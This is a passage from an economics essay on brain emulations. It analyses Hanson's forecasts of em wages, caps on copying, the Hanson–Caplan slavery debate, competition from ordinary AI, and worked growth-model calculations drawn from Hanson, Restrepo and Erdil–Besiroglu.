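A falling hourly wage needn't make an emulation poorer. If chip prices halve, competition eventually cuts the lawyer's wage from $20 to $10, but an hour of work still buys two hours of existence. What she can afford depends on the ratio of her wage to her running cost. Most other things she might want are cheap. At the hardware prices worked out earlier, convincing virtual surroundings cost less than 1/2,000 as much as the brain, so they would add less than half a cent to an hour of existence that costs $10.

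Hanson expects labor's share of world income to rise even as wages fall. For example, if a million people earn $50 an hour in an economy that produces $83 million an hour, labor gets 60% of income. If 100 million emulations later earn $20 an hour in an economy that produces $2.9 billion an hour, labor gets 69%, although pay has fallen by more than half. The share rises only if employers take on enough extra workers to outweigh the lower pay, which depends on the demand for labor. In 1994, Hanson expected this to happen because he thought cheap workers would replace some of the computers and other tools that expensive workers use.

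The workers could spend very little of this income as they liked. An emulation that earns $20 per hour of work and spends all of it to keep running passes its whole wage to whoever owns the hardware. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that labor's share will probably fall toward zero in the long run if machines fully automate work. The two forecasts differ less than they seem to, because an accountant who treated emulations as equipment would record the same payments as capital income. Bryan Caplan (2011), a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason, summarized the resulting distribution as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon had argued that population growth makes people richer. In Caplan's version, humans live well because they own land, capital and many robots, while the robots have only their wages.

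### Whether entry would stay free

The lawyer's wage falls because anyone who can pay for hardware can add another worker. Hanson's *Brain emulation economies* (2015) points out that emulations can multiply only as fast as factories build computers for them, so a shortage of chips would slow the fall. But the workers wouldn't gain from the shortage. It would raise the rent on chips, which is part of the cost of running an emulation, and the extra rent would go to the chips' owners.

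A shortage of suitable people is more serious. Hanson, in *Caplan Debate Status*, says that the first scans will destroy the brain, so the first volunteers must give up their biological lives, and he expects them to be at the peak of their careers. But one participant in *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, argued that people who don't identify with their copies will consent with few or no assurances about how the copies will live. The price of scanning is a greater obstacle. At the $100 billion per brain estimated earlier, 1,000 scans would cost $100 trillion, most of a year's world output. The factor-of-four claim therefore applies to a mature industry, in which scanning has become perhaps a thousand times cheaper. Before that, a handful of copy families might do most of the work.

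Even a handful of competing families of copies might be enough to bring wages down. Suppose that a 1% cut in the wage leads employers to hire about 2% more hours, and that an hour of work costs $20 to supply, including rest. A family that controlled the whole trade would earn the most by limiting its copies until the wage reached $40. In the standard Cournot model of competition among a few sellers, where each family chooses how many copies to run given the others' numbers, the wage would be $26.67 with two families and $21.05 with ten. The families could agree to hold the wage at $40, but then each could make $20 an hour on every extra copy it secretly added. Such a cartel might last for some time with a few families, but probably not with hundreds.

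### What a cap on copies would do

Governments could try to limit the number of copies, which a cartel can't do. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives a formula for how tight the limit would have to be. If output is A × L^a × K^b, where L is the number of workers, K is capital and A is technology, then the wage is proportional to L^(a−1). If a is one half, the wage doubles when the number of workers falls to a quarter. The table assumes that free entry would lead to a billion copies at $20 an hour, and that capital and technology stay the same.

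| Copies allowed | Hourly wage | Gain per hour from one hidden copy | Output, relative to free entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $20 | none | 100% |
| 250 million | $40 | $20 | 50% |
| 40 million | $100 | $80 | 20% |
| 10 million | $200 | $180 | 10% |

To keep the lawyer's old wage, the government would have to prevent 99 of every 100 copies from being made. In practice the cap would have to be tighter, because investors would build fewer machines for so few workers. A minimum wage of $200 would put the economy in the same row of the table, since employers would hire only 10 million copies at that wage.

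Hanson and Hughes (2007), in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, argued over whether anyone should want this. James Hughes, a bioethicist, had called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" and wanted redistribution and a slower transition. Hanson answered that keeping wages far above the cost of a copy requires preventing the vast majority of emulations from existing, and that it isn't obvious who the deserving poor are. The poorest individuals belong to the most copied families, but those families may be among the richest as a whole. The emulations prevented from existing could be the worst off of all, although that depends on whether never creating someone can wrong them.

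Enforcement is the more practical difficulty. *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, a post on Hanson's blog, warns that if emulations cost $10 a year to create but earned $100 a year, many people would be tempted to run stolen copies on secret computers and torture them into working. The post borrows a parallel from the economist Paul Krugman. Serfdom had withered away in crowded medieval Europe, where free labor was cheap, but it took hold in Russia in the 16th century, when newly conquered land made labor scarce and would have pushed wages up. Hanson (2012) said in a talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, that only "very draconian intervention globally" could stop wages from falling.

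A cap on the number of emulations would probably be easier to enforce in the early years than this suggests. The emulation costed earlier needs 20,000 chips and at least 14 megawatts of power, which would be hard to hide, so an inspector could count emulations by counting large data centers. Enforcement becomes hard once the hardware shrinks to something like an office computer, but by then some people would be benefiting from the cap and others would already be enforcing it. A country that enforced the cap alone would still lose business to countries that didn't.

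Participants in *Superintelligence 18* also discussed a softer rule, under which each copy family gets one vote and one basic income regardless of its size, and has to support its own copies. The rule wouldn't raise the wage, but it would stop heavily copied families from diluting everyone else's share. Most individuals could still be poor, because most would belong to the families that copied themselves most.

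### Owned copies and Caplan's objection

The argument so far holds whether or not emulations own themselves. Any gap between the wage and the running cost goes to the emulation if it owns itself, and otherwise to its owner. But an owner doesn't need a volunteer, so slavery could produce cheap labor even if every capable person would refuse to be copied at low pay.

Caplan (2016) thinks that a large majority of emulations would in effect be slaves with little human personality. He argues that most people won't regard them as human, so the law won't protect them, and that the humans who control the first copies will choose docile originals. Slave owners in the past had a selfish reason for restraint because they didn't know what each slave could do. In an earlier exchange with Hanson, Caplan gave the example of an owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output and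 has to kill 90% of the workforce. An owner of emulations can avoid this problem by running a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, seeing what they achieve, and demanding the same from all the others on pain of torture.

Hanson had already answered Caplan's earlier statements of this view in *The Future of Slavery*, which reviews the economics of slavery. Owners used pain to keep full control in work such as mining, rowing and picking cotton. Where the work needed judgment or initiative, they more often let slaves manage the details and keep some of the proceeds, and debt could serve much the same purpose. Most emulated work would be of this more complex kind. Hanson concedes that a single enslaved emulation could supply copies for a whole slave sector, so the extent of slavery would depend on how many jobs are done better by force, not on the number of victims available. His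 history isn't entirely reliable. He put slaves at about 10% of the population in the US South, but in 1860 they were about a third of the population of the slave states. The blogger Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some of the review's statements were wrong.

Hanson and Caplan disagree most about whether fear improves skilled work. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson says that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical labor. He adds that the few hundred most productive people alive today, who he says are the best guide to emulations, don't work under such threats. Caplan answers that the research Hanson relies on covers workers who are free to quit. His counterexample is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb quickly under threat of death. This is one case, and those scientists may have had other reasons to work hard.

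Caplan's two predictions also weaken each other, because the better employers are at finding humble workaholics, the less they need to threaten their workers. An owner who forces the lawyer to work 16 hours a day instead of 12 pays $15 for an hour of work instead of $20, and comes out ahead if her hourly output falls by less than a quarter. But if anyone is able and content to work 16 hours a day that productively, copies of that person will already have taken over the market. Slavery is profitable only if terror gets enough extra work out of people, compared with the most willing volunteer, to cover the cost of guards.

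Supervision would also be awkward. In a comment on Caplan's 2016 post, Peter McCluskey pointed out that a human owner who checks on fast emulations once a day leaves them unsupervised for years of their own time, as if they were ship's captains on a very long voyage. Emulated overseers could keep up with them, but someone would have to make sure the overseers could be trusted.

Caplan believes that emulations would be like robots. If he is right, Hanson's book would change far more than the wage, because an hour of labor would still cost an employer something close to the running cost. Caplan judged 80% of a sample of the book's claims to be wrong. Hanson recounted the same list in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* and got 63%, or 31% excluding the disagreements that came from Caplan's belief about robots. Those disagreements concerned matters such as friendship, identity and personality.

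### How well a poor emulation would live

Hanson describes emulations as poor but comfortable, free of hunger, pain, sickness and grime, with excellent entertainment and an indefinite retirement. In his review of the book, Caplan asks why their creators wouldn't use hunger and pain as threats, and carry the threats out now and then to keep them credible. He also finds it no comfort that nearly all animals and most humans before the last few centuries lived near subsistence, since no parent would be reassured to hear it about a child. (Caplan himself doesn't believe that emulations would be conscious, so he regards even the slave economy as a great outcome, for humans.)

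If emulations are free, the comfortable surroundings at least are plausible, because they cost little. A participant in *Superintelligence 18* objected that workers who didn't care about luxury would outcompete those distracted by it, but that is mainly a reason to keep luxury out of the office. Free time is less plausible, because each hour off costs the lawyer the full $10, about two thousand times as much as the beautiful virtual house she might spend it in, and competition favors people who want less time off. Working twelve hours a day without days off comes to 84 hours a week. By Hanson's figures, men in the United States, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850.

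## Testing how much depends on the demand for labor

Free entry by copies keeps the wage close to the running cost, while demand determines how many copies find work. If an hour of an emulated lawyer's work costs $20 to supply, competition brings the wage to about $20 whether clients want a thousand lawyers or a billion. If no client will pay more than $15, nobody runs an emulated lawyer. Demand also determines whether anyone can earn more than $20, because a premium lasts only while buyers have no cheaper way to get the same work.

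A forecaster therefore needs to know how much one more hour of labor adds to output when labor is already abundant. That depends on which other inputs production requires and on what else could do the same work.

### A model in which computing power replaces labor

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which either people or computers can do any kind of work. The amount of each kind of work done is L + Q/α, where L is human labor, Q is the computing power assigned to that work, and α is the computing power it takes to match one person. For physical work, Q also includes the energy the machines use.

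Emulations fit easily into this model. An emulation can do whatever its original could, so once emulations exist, α for any kind of work is at most the computing power needed to keep one emulation working, including what it uses while resting. α is lower for work that another program can do with less computing power.

Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, which is the paper's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that computing power grows without limit. Restrepo also assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every kind of work doubles output. Work that seems to need a human touch has a high α. In Restrepo's example, a patient might prefer a human therapist to an equally good program, but probably not to a team of superhuman experts available at any hour.

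The model divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires either the amount of that work or its marginal value (the value of a little more of it) to grow without limit too. Restrepo suggests energy production, logistics, science and national security as examples. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while both its amount and its marginal value stay bounded. Crafts, hospitality, design and academic economics might be supplementary.

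Computers eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose only people maintained power stations while computers did everything else. Computing power would keep growing but maintenance wouldn't, so an extra hour of maintenance would become more valuable until it was worth assigning computers to do it.

In a small example of what happens to wages, 100 workers and some computers draft and check contracts. Computers need 10 units of computing power to match one worker at drafting and 40 to match one at checking. Hourly output in dollars is 20 × √(drafting × checking), so both tasks are essential.

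| Units of computing power | Hourly output | Cost of the computing that would replace a checker | Hourly wage | Labor's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2,000 | $40 | $10 | 50% |
| 4,000 | $4,000 | $20 | $20 | 50% |
| 16,000 | $10,000 | $20 | $20 | 20% |
| 396,000 | $200,000 | $20 | $20 | 1% |

In the first two rows, computers do all the drafting and people do all the checking. More computing power raises the wage, because each checker has more drafts to work on. At 4,000 units, the marginal product of computing power has fallen to 50 cents a unit, so the 40 units that would replace a checker cost $20, the same as the wage. Beyond that point computers also do some of the checking, so both tasks can expand together and the wage stops rising.

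Each worker is then worth the same as 40 units of computing power, so output is 50 cents × (computing power + 40 × the number of workers). Restrepo proves that, for any production function that meets the assumptions, output becomes A × (Q + H) when all work is a bottleneck. Here A is the output from one more unit of computing power, Q is the economy's total computing power, and H is the computing power needed to replace every worker in the most demanding work they can do. Output is linear in computing power because nothing else is in fixed supply, so a larger economy repeats the same mix of tasks on a larger scale.

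Workers who do the remaining supplementary work cannot earn more than the cost of the computing power that would replace them, or computers would do the work instead. Total pay is therefore capped while output grows, so labor's share of output goes to zero.

If emulations were the only machines that could replace people, the replacement cost would be about the same for every job, and wages would converge on roughly the cost of running an emulation, adjusted for rest. Hanson reaches the same result from the willingness of copies to enter a trade, while Restrepo derives it from employers' ability to buy computing power instead of labor.

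Restrepo doesn't calibrate the model to data but does give some magnitudes. The world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and a brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸, so eight billion brains have between 8,000 and 8 million times the computing power of all existing computers. Computing power would have to double 13 to 23 times to match them, at which point labor's share could be no more than half. The result describes a distant limit, with no date for reaching it.

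The path to the limit could be smooth or abrupt. If hardware is the constraint, automation spreads gradually and total wages rise on the way. If software is the constraint, a worker's pay drops suddenly when a program becomes able to do the last task that had required a person. If the first emulation cost $40,000 an hour, it would replace hardly anyone, and its effects would spread as chips got cheaper. But if chips became cheap long before brain science made emulation possible, the first working emulation would make almost every job replaceable at once.

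In their response in *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question whether computing power will keep growing. The annual improvement in microprocessors' performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, and manufacturing is approaching atomic limits. The parallel chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, and the price of computing still seems to be falling by about a third a year. If computing power stopped growing, the number of emulations would too.

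### How emulated workers change labor's share

Restrepo expects labor's share of income to vanish, while Hanson expects it to rise. Much of this difference comes from how they define labor. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson counts as labor both the work people do and the work of any machine smart enough to take a person's place. An emulation's pay is therefore labor income under Hanson's definition, but income from computing power in Restrepo's model.

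Suppose labor in Hanson's sense earns 25% of output, the figure in the paper's numerical example, and machines supply 99 of every 100 hours. People then earn 0.25% of output and machines earn 24.75%. Hanson would report a labor share of 25%, while Restrepo would report 0.25%. Both would agree that people's share goes to zero as machines multiply.

Hanson's and Restrepo's models still differ on the wage itself. In Hanson's model, it falls as fast as computer prices because machine workers multiply faster than the factories, roads and other capital they work with. In Restrepo's, it levels off because computing power and labor are the only inputs.

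Hanson's growth model also doesn't produce the rise in labor's share of income that *The Age of Em* forecasts. Its production function keeps the combined share of people and machine workers constant, because when the wage falls, employers hire just enough extra labor to offset it. For the share to rise, employers must be able to replace equipment with cheap workers more easily than this function allows. That is plausible for some equipment, such as software that mainly saves the time of expensive workers, but much less so for land or power stations.

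### When land, energy or materials run short

Thompson and colleagues object that materials such as rare earths could still limit growth, no matter how much work computers can do. Restrepo's results would then hold only if AI could replace materials, space and energy as well as labor.

Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI argues that a scarce complement of this kind could push wages below what a person needs to survive. Let output be A × L^a × W^(1−a), where L is labor, W is a fixed amount of land and A is technology. As in the earlier example of a cap on copies, the wage is proportional to L^(a−1). If a is 0.6 and labor grows 100-fold, output and total land rent each grow by a factor of 100^0.6, or about 16. The wage is multiplied by 100^(−0.4), so it falls to about 16% of its old level.

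This result depends heavily on how much of the economy is fixed. If capital can grow along with labor, only the exponent on land holds wages down.

| What grows 100-fold | Exponent on the fixed inputs | Wage afterwards | Improvement in technology that would restore the wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor only | 0.4 | 16% | 6.3 times |
| Labor and capital | 0.1 | 63% | 1.6 times |
| Labor and capital | 0.012 | 95% | 1.06 times |

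The exponent in the last row comes from the size of the mining industry, which according to Forethought makes up 1.2% of US output. This figure is only a rough guide to the importance of natural resources, since it leaves out urban land, among other things. The production function also assumes that the share of income paid for land never changes. If land is hard to replace, its share will rise as it becomes scarcer, and the wage will fall further. But farmers have found ways to grow food on ever less land, which is some reason to expect that other inputs will substitute for it.

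In the short run, ordinary capital is the more likely bottleneck. Epoch AI compares the world's supply of computing, which doubles every few years, with the US railroad network, which would take a huge effort to double. Machine workers could therefore multiply much faster than the equipment they need, a situation close to the first row of the table. These workers could also build infrastructure and improve technology, so wages might stay level or even rise for many years.

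Barnett doubts that technology can keep up forever. If productivity grew just 1% a year, it would multiply by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, more workers have to share the same land and energy. Landowners might earn more by using their land for computers than for crops, which would make food expensive just as wages fell. Barnett guesses that human wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. These odds don't come from the formula, which gives no dates.

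Emulations' wages stop falling when they reach the cost of running an emulation. Suppose lawyers initially earn $200 an hour and the labor exponent is 0.6. A 100-fold increase in labor lowers the wage to about $32, and a 316-fold increase lowers it to $20. If an hour of emulated work costs $20 to supply, copying stops there. If it costs $2, copying continues until labor has grown 100,000-fold. Scarce land therefore mostly limits the number of emulations. It can also raise the wage floor, because emulations have to pay higher prices for the land and energy that data centers need.

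Restrepo answers some of this pessimism by arguing that, in the basic model, total wages can't fall below their level before AI, because a group of workers could always withdraw and produce as they did before. If production also needs land, the group would have to compete with the AI economy for it, and wages alone could fall. Wages and land rents together would still rise, but that helps only people who own land. Thompson and colleagues add that the comparison starts from an economy with no automation, so it doesn't show that workers gain by moving from today's partly automated economy to a fully automated one. They also warn that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to hold wages below workers' marginal product.

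Constant returns might also fail because of consumers' preferences, which the function in Restrepo's model covers along with production. Thompson and colleagues point out that people become satiated with some goods and spend more on healthcare, entertainment and education as they get richer. If an economy made twice as much of everything, people might not buy it all at the old prices. Owners might instead invest the surplus in more factories and computers, and demand for labor would then depend on how long they want to keep building.

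### Competition from ordinary AI

An employer compares an emulation with every other way to get the work done. Suppose an emulated lawyer costs $20 an hour to run and drafts two contracts an hour, so she has to charge at least $10 a contract. If an ordinary AI program drafts an equally good contract for $1, an employer will pay her at most $2 an hour, and nobody will run her. Her wage can't be higher than the AI's price for the same work or lower than her running cost, so she has a job only while the AI's price is higher than that cost.

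The ceiling can also eliminate a specialty whose workers could still cover their running cost. In the earlier example, a job with room for only one worker had to pay about $42 an hour, because no other copies shared the cost of training. If AI can do the same work for $30, nobody will pay to train the specialist. A specialist who is already trained will keep working at $30, since the training cost is sunk and $30 still exceeds the running cost of $20.

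Cheaper chips wouldn't save the lawyer's job. If chip prices halve, her contracts cost $5 and the AI's cost 50 cents, which is still ten times cheaper. The gap closes only if the software for running brains improves faster than AI software. On the figures used earlier, one emulation needs 20,000 H100s, while a program that merely matches a brain's abilities needs 15 by Carlsmith's estimate. The hardware for one emulation could therefore run about 1,300 such programs.

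Economists often answer fears about automation with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Epoch AI points out that this guarantees a gain from trade but not a wage a person can live on. Comparative advantage helps emulations even less than it helps people. A person who loses a job to AI can still work at something else for a low wage. But an emulation exists only while somebody pays for its chips, and those chips could run the AI instead, so to get hired it has to produce at least as much per chip as the AI would.

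Hanson avoided this problem by assuming that ordinary AI would be less than halfway to human level when emulations arrived, but AI in 2026 has already passed that point. Even the optimistic date for the first human emulation is two decades away, so emulations would compete with the AI of the 2040s or later.

The best case for emulations is that they and ordinary AI might be good at different things. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson said that if machines were very unlike people, there would be many jobs for each, whereas emulations are close substitutes for people. By the same reasoning, emulations and ordinary AI could divide the work.

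A version of the model in Hanson's 2001 paper can describe this division. It ranks jobs by the size of people's advantage over computers, and computers do every job below a certain point. Emulations can take the place of people in the model. If AI is cheaper in 90% of jobs, and each job accounts for an equal share of labor income, emulations earn 10% of that income. Because every job makes the others more valuable, better AI increases demand for the work emulations still do. With free entry, this higher demand leads to more copies rather than higher pay.

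In Hanson's original version, falling computer prices move the dividing point quickly. In one example, computers go from doing 25% of jobs to 75% in four years. Emulations wouldn't lose jobs to falling computer prices, because cheaper chips lower their cost too. They would still lose jobs whenever AI software improved, because their software can't change as freely.

Emulations will therefore do most of the work in an economy only if AI progress stalls or AI stays more expensive than emulations in a large class of essential jobs. Both are possible. But if AI can do nearly all work for less than it costs to run an emulation, cheap copying won't create a mass labor market for emulations, and most of their jobs will come from buyers who specifically want a person.

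### Work that buyers want from a person

Some goods lose their value if a machine makes them. Thompson and colleagues give sport as an example, because human struggle and achievement are much of what spectators pay for. Forethought calls such goods "human-intrinsic" and shows that even a mild taste for them could in principle keep labor's share of income high.

Its example gives a consumer 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) units of satisfaction from K machine-made goods and 1 − e^(−L) from L hours of human work. With L fixed at 1, about 9% of spending goes to human work when K is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10. The share rises because each additional machine-made good adds less satisfaction, while human work stays scarce.

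That scarcity disappears if buyers accept emulations as human. If copying raises L to 10 while K is 10, human work again takes only 9% of spending, because the consumer has nearly enough of it too. A general preference for human minds would give emulations work, but at a wage close to the cost of running them. If buyers insist on biological humans, emulations get none of the work.

Only a preference for a particular person can keep an emulation's wage well above the floor. A patient may want the doctor who has treated her for years, and any copy made since her last visit would remember her. A company's shareholders may want its founder's judgment. Only one copy family can supply that person's work, so the family can charge more than its running cost as long as its members don't undercut each other. In the earlier cartel example, a single seller did best by charging $40 for an hour that cost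 $20 to supply. The family might need very few copies, though, especially if one decision or performance can serve everyone.

Governments could also reserve jobs for people. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* quotes the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. They find that enough such jobs could keep human wages growing even when machines can do everything. Lawmakers would have to decide whether an emulated judge counts as human. If so, they would also need to limit the number of copies, or the reserved jobs would soon pay no more than other jobs.

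Forethought doubts that a taste for human work will be strong enough to matter much in the long run. Enjoying a human service takes time that people could spend on machine-made alternatives, and they give up more as those alternatives improve. Many people who prefer a driverless taxi wouldn't choose one with a driver even if it were free. New products also keep arriving to compete with old ones. Coca-Cola Original's share of US soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today, even though no other soda is exactly the same. The markets where people already pay to see other people perform are small. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of US output, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6% of output.

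## Calculating a growth rate from a model

When factories can build workers, the labor force can grow as fast as people are willing to pay for it. Hanson's 2001 model calculates the resulting economic growth rate, and its algebra is short enough to work through in full.

### The production function

In the model, yearly output is

Y = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

L is labor, M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital (factories, roads, education and so on), and A is the general level of technology. Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%, so 1% more labor means 0.25% more output. Growth rates therefore add up:

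growth of Y = growth of A + 0.25 × growth of L + 0.5 × growth of K + 0.02 × growth of M

The exponents sum to 0.77, so an economy that doubles its labor, computers and other capital produces only 1.7 times as much. Hanson assumes diminishing returns because otherwise growth could keep speeding up instead of settling at a steady rate.

Labor is L = H + U, where H is work by people and U is work by emulations and other machines that can replace human workers. The model takes three trends as given. General technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5% a year, and the price of computers halves every two years, which is a continuous rate of decline of 34.7% a year. The hardware that runs machine workers gets cheaper at the same rate as computers.

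### What investors build

How fast K and M grow depends on what investors find worth building. The marginal product of other capital is 0.5 × Y/K. As long as this exceeds the interest rate, investors keep adding capital, which lowers Y/K until the marginal product equals the interest rate. If the interest rate is constant, Y/K must be constant, so other capital grows at the same rate as output.

A computer has to earn more than the interest rate, because it loses value as newer ones get cheaper. At 5% interest, a $1,000 computer must bring in $397 a year, of which $50 is interest and $347 makes up for the falling price. Investors buy computers until their marginal product, 0.02 × Y/M, falls to this yearly cost. The cost falls by 34.7% a year along with the price, so Y/M, the ratio of output to computers, must fall that fast as well. The number of computers therefore grows 34.7 percentage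 points a year faster than output.

### From 4.3% to 45%

Let g be the growth rate of output. While people do all the work that requires intelligence, labor grows by 1.5% a year, and

g = 1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.5g + 0.02 × (g + 34.7%)

The terms without g come to 2.07%, and those with g come to 0.52g. So g is 2.07% divided by 0.48, or 4.3% a year, and output doubles every 16 years.

During this period wages rise by 2.8% a year, the growth of output per person, while the yearly cost of a machine worker falls by 34.7%. If a machine worker costs 200 times as much as a person, which is the ratio between the $40,000 emulation and the $200 professional, the two costs meet after about 14 years. Investors then start building machine workers, and they continue until the marginal product of labor equals the yearly cost of a computer. From then on, machine workers multiply as ordinary computers do, 34.7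 points faster than output. Once they far outnumber people, total labor grows at that rate too:

g = 1% + 0.25 × (g + 34.7%) + 0.5g + 0.02 × (g + 34.7%)

Now the terms without g come to 10.36% and those with g to 0.77g. Dividing 10.36% by 0.23 gives 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months. (This is a continuous rate. Over a full year, output would rise by 57%.)

The growth rate is ten times higher for two reasons. The inputs affected by falling computer prices used to have a combined exponent of 0.02 and now have one of 0.27, which makes the numerator five times larger. Extra output can also now buy extra labor, which produces more output, and this feedback roughly halves the denominator.

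The wage equals the yearly cost of a computer, so it halves every two years. The number of machine workers grows by 45% plus 34.7%, or about 80% a year, and doubles every ten months. In Restrepo's model, output would grow as fast as computing power. Here it grows more slowly, because factories and roads grow only as fast as output, and returns diminish. If humans own a fixed share of all the capital, their income per person would still double about every 19 months while wages fell.

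Hanson expected readers to find an 18-month doubling time hard to believe, so he cited an earlier projection based on the history of world growth. Its median forecast was that the economy would begin doubling every one to two years around 2025. That date has passed without such a change. This counts against the projection more than against the model, because in the model growth jumps only once machines supply most of the labor.

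### Changing the assumptions

The 45% depends mostly on the price of computers.

| Assumption changed | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18 months |
| Work with an exponent of 0.05 stays human-only | 31% | 27 months |
| Computer prices halve every four years | 25% | 34 months |
| Computer prices stop falling | 4.3% | 16 years |
| All exponents 20% higher, with slower general technology to match past growth | 152% | under 6 months |

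If computers stopped getting cheaper after machine workers arrived, the economy would boom while investors built the machine workers, but growth would then return to roughly its old rate. In this model, copying workers isn't enough to sustain fast growth, because returns diminish. The four-year row could realistically apply to emulations, because the cost of computing may fall only half as fast as hardware prices once energy becomes a major expense.

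The human-only row assumes that customers insist on people for some services. Growth is slower, but wages for this work rise by about 30% a year instead of halving every two years. Reserving a fairly small sector for humans therefore changes the forecast for human wages far more than the forecast for growth.

### When technology improves with experience

Hanson also tries a version in which technology improves through practice. General technology rises with total past output raised to the power 0.23. The price of computers falls with the total number ever made raised to the power 0.89, so each doubling of that number cuts the price by 46%. He chose these powers to reproduce the trends he assumed earlier, so the model still gives 4.3% growth without machine workers.

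General technology now grows at 0.23g, and computer prices fall at about 8 times g. If h is the exponent on work that only people do, and computers of both kinds have the remaining 0.27 − h, the growth equation becomes

g = (h × 1.5%) / (0.27 − 9 × (0.27 − h))

The denominator is a small difference between two larger numbers, so a tiny change in h can change the fraction's value a lot. The table uses unrounded values.

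| Exponent on human-only work | Bottom of the fraction | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.087 | 16 years |
| 0.241 | 0.006 | 13 months |
| 0.24 | below zero | no steady growth |

When the denominator is negative, growth keeps accelerating. In the original version, lowering the exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 only shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 14. Nobody can measure such an exponent to three decimal places, so the learning version can't give a useful growth rate. It does show that a small amount of machine labor could set off rapid growth if experience improves technology this strongly.

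### What the model leaves out

Capital in the model never wears out. This simplification is fairly harmless, because depreciation at a constant rate would raise the return investors require without changing the steady growth rate.

The lack of building delays is more serious. In the model, investors can produce any kind of capital instantly. But if a power station takes five years to build, an economy growing at 45% will be more than nine times as large when the station opens as when it was ordered. The economy would also have to invest much more of its output. If investors require a return five percentage points above the growth rate, investment in the model rises from about 25% of output before the transition to 70% after it. Saving less wouldn't lower the final growth rate, but it would reduce capital, and therefore output, at every point along the way.

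The production function doesn't include land and ores, but its diminishing returns partly capture the limits they place on output. Its exponents sum to 0.77, which has the same effect as adding a fixed input with an exponent of 0.23. That is much larger than the 0.012 suggested earlier by mining's share of US output, so the model's assumptions about resources aren't especially optimistic. Like the earlier land example, though, the model assumes a constant exponent.

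Economists have also criticized the step L = H + U. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that later models that add machines to human labor in the same way require machines to replace labor far more easily than existing estimates suggest. The objection is weaker for emulations than for most automation, because those estimates come from machines that could do only part of a person's job, while an emulation by definition does the whole job. The formula also assumes that machines can take over every job at once, an assumption Hanson relaxes in a version with many job types.

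### Explosive growth without cheaper computers

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines whether AI that can replace workers would push world growth above 30% a year. One of its models has constant returns, no technological progress and a fixed price for machine workers. Labor has an exponent of 0.7 and capital 0.3. If the economy starts with the US labor force and capital stock, growth reaches 30% when a machine worker costs at most $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output saved. At a saving rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000.

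The limit is low because saving has to pay for all the growth. If an economy saves 20% of its output and its capital grows by 30% a year, that capital, including the machine workers, can be worth at most two-thirds of a year's output. The growth rate in this model is proportional to the saving rate, and it rises by a factor of about 1.6 each time the price of a machine worker halves.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that a machine worker would cost about $15,000. They assume Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second and the H100's peak speed at very low precision. At the general-purpose speed used earlier, the same worker needs 15 chips. At their price of $30,000 per chip, the worker costs $450,000, and the calculated growth rate is under 3%.

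The 20,000-chip emulation would cost $600 million. If it runs at a speed-up of 5 and works 12 hours a day, it does the work of about 11 people, so the price is $55 million per worker. Reaching $15,000 takes about 12 halvings, or 19 years if prices halve every 1.6 years. The same emulation could compete with a $200-an-hour professional after only five or six halvings. Emulations could therefore be common in well-paid professions for about a decade before growth reaches 30% in this model, though copies of unusually productive people would shorten the gap.

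Research could speed up growth. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate for the US economy which implies that doubling research effort raises productivity by a factor of about 2^0.32 in the long run. If machines can do both research and production, growth accelerates when the exponents on all the inputs that can be manufactured add up to more than 1 − 0.32, or 0.68. In Hanson's function they add up to 0.77 once labor can be manufactured, so by this test growth would accelerate even with his diminishing returns.

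Their case against explosive growth includes the building delays and fixed resources that Hanson omits. They find that delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly, and note that China sustained growth of about 10% a year while it was catching up. Only about 1% to 2% of habitable land is built up, so land alone might allow output to grow roughly 100-fold. At 45% a year, the economy would use up that room in a little over ten years. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

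### Weak links

Computing power has become vastly cheaper without changing US growth. The Stanford economist Charles Jones notes that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s (article summarized in Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). Income per person has still kept growing at about 2% a year.

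Hanson's formula can account for this. If computing increases 100 million-fold and nothing else changes, output rises by only about 45% with an exponent of 0.02, but about 145-fold with an exponent of 0.27. The disagreement is therefore about whether the exponent can rise from 0.02 to 0.27.

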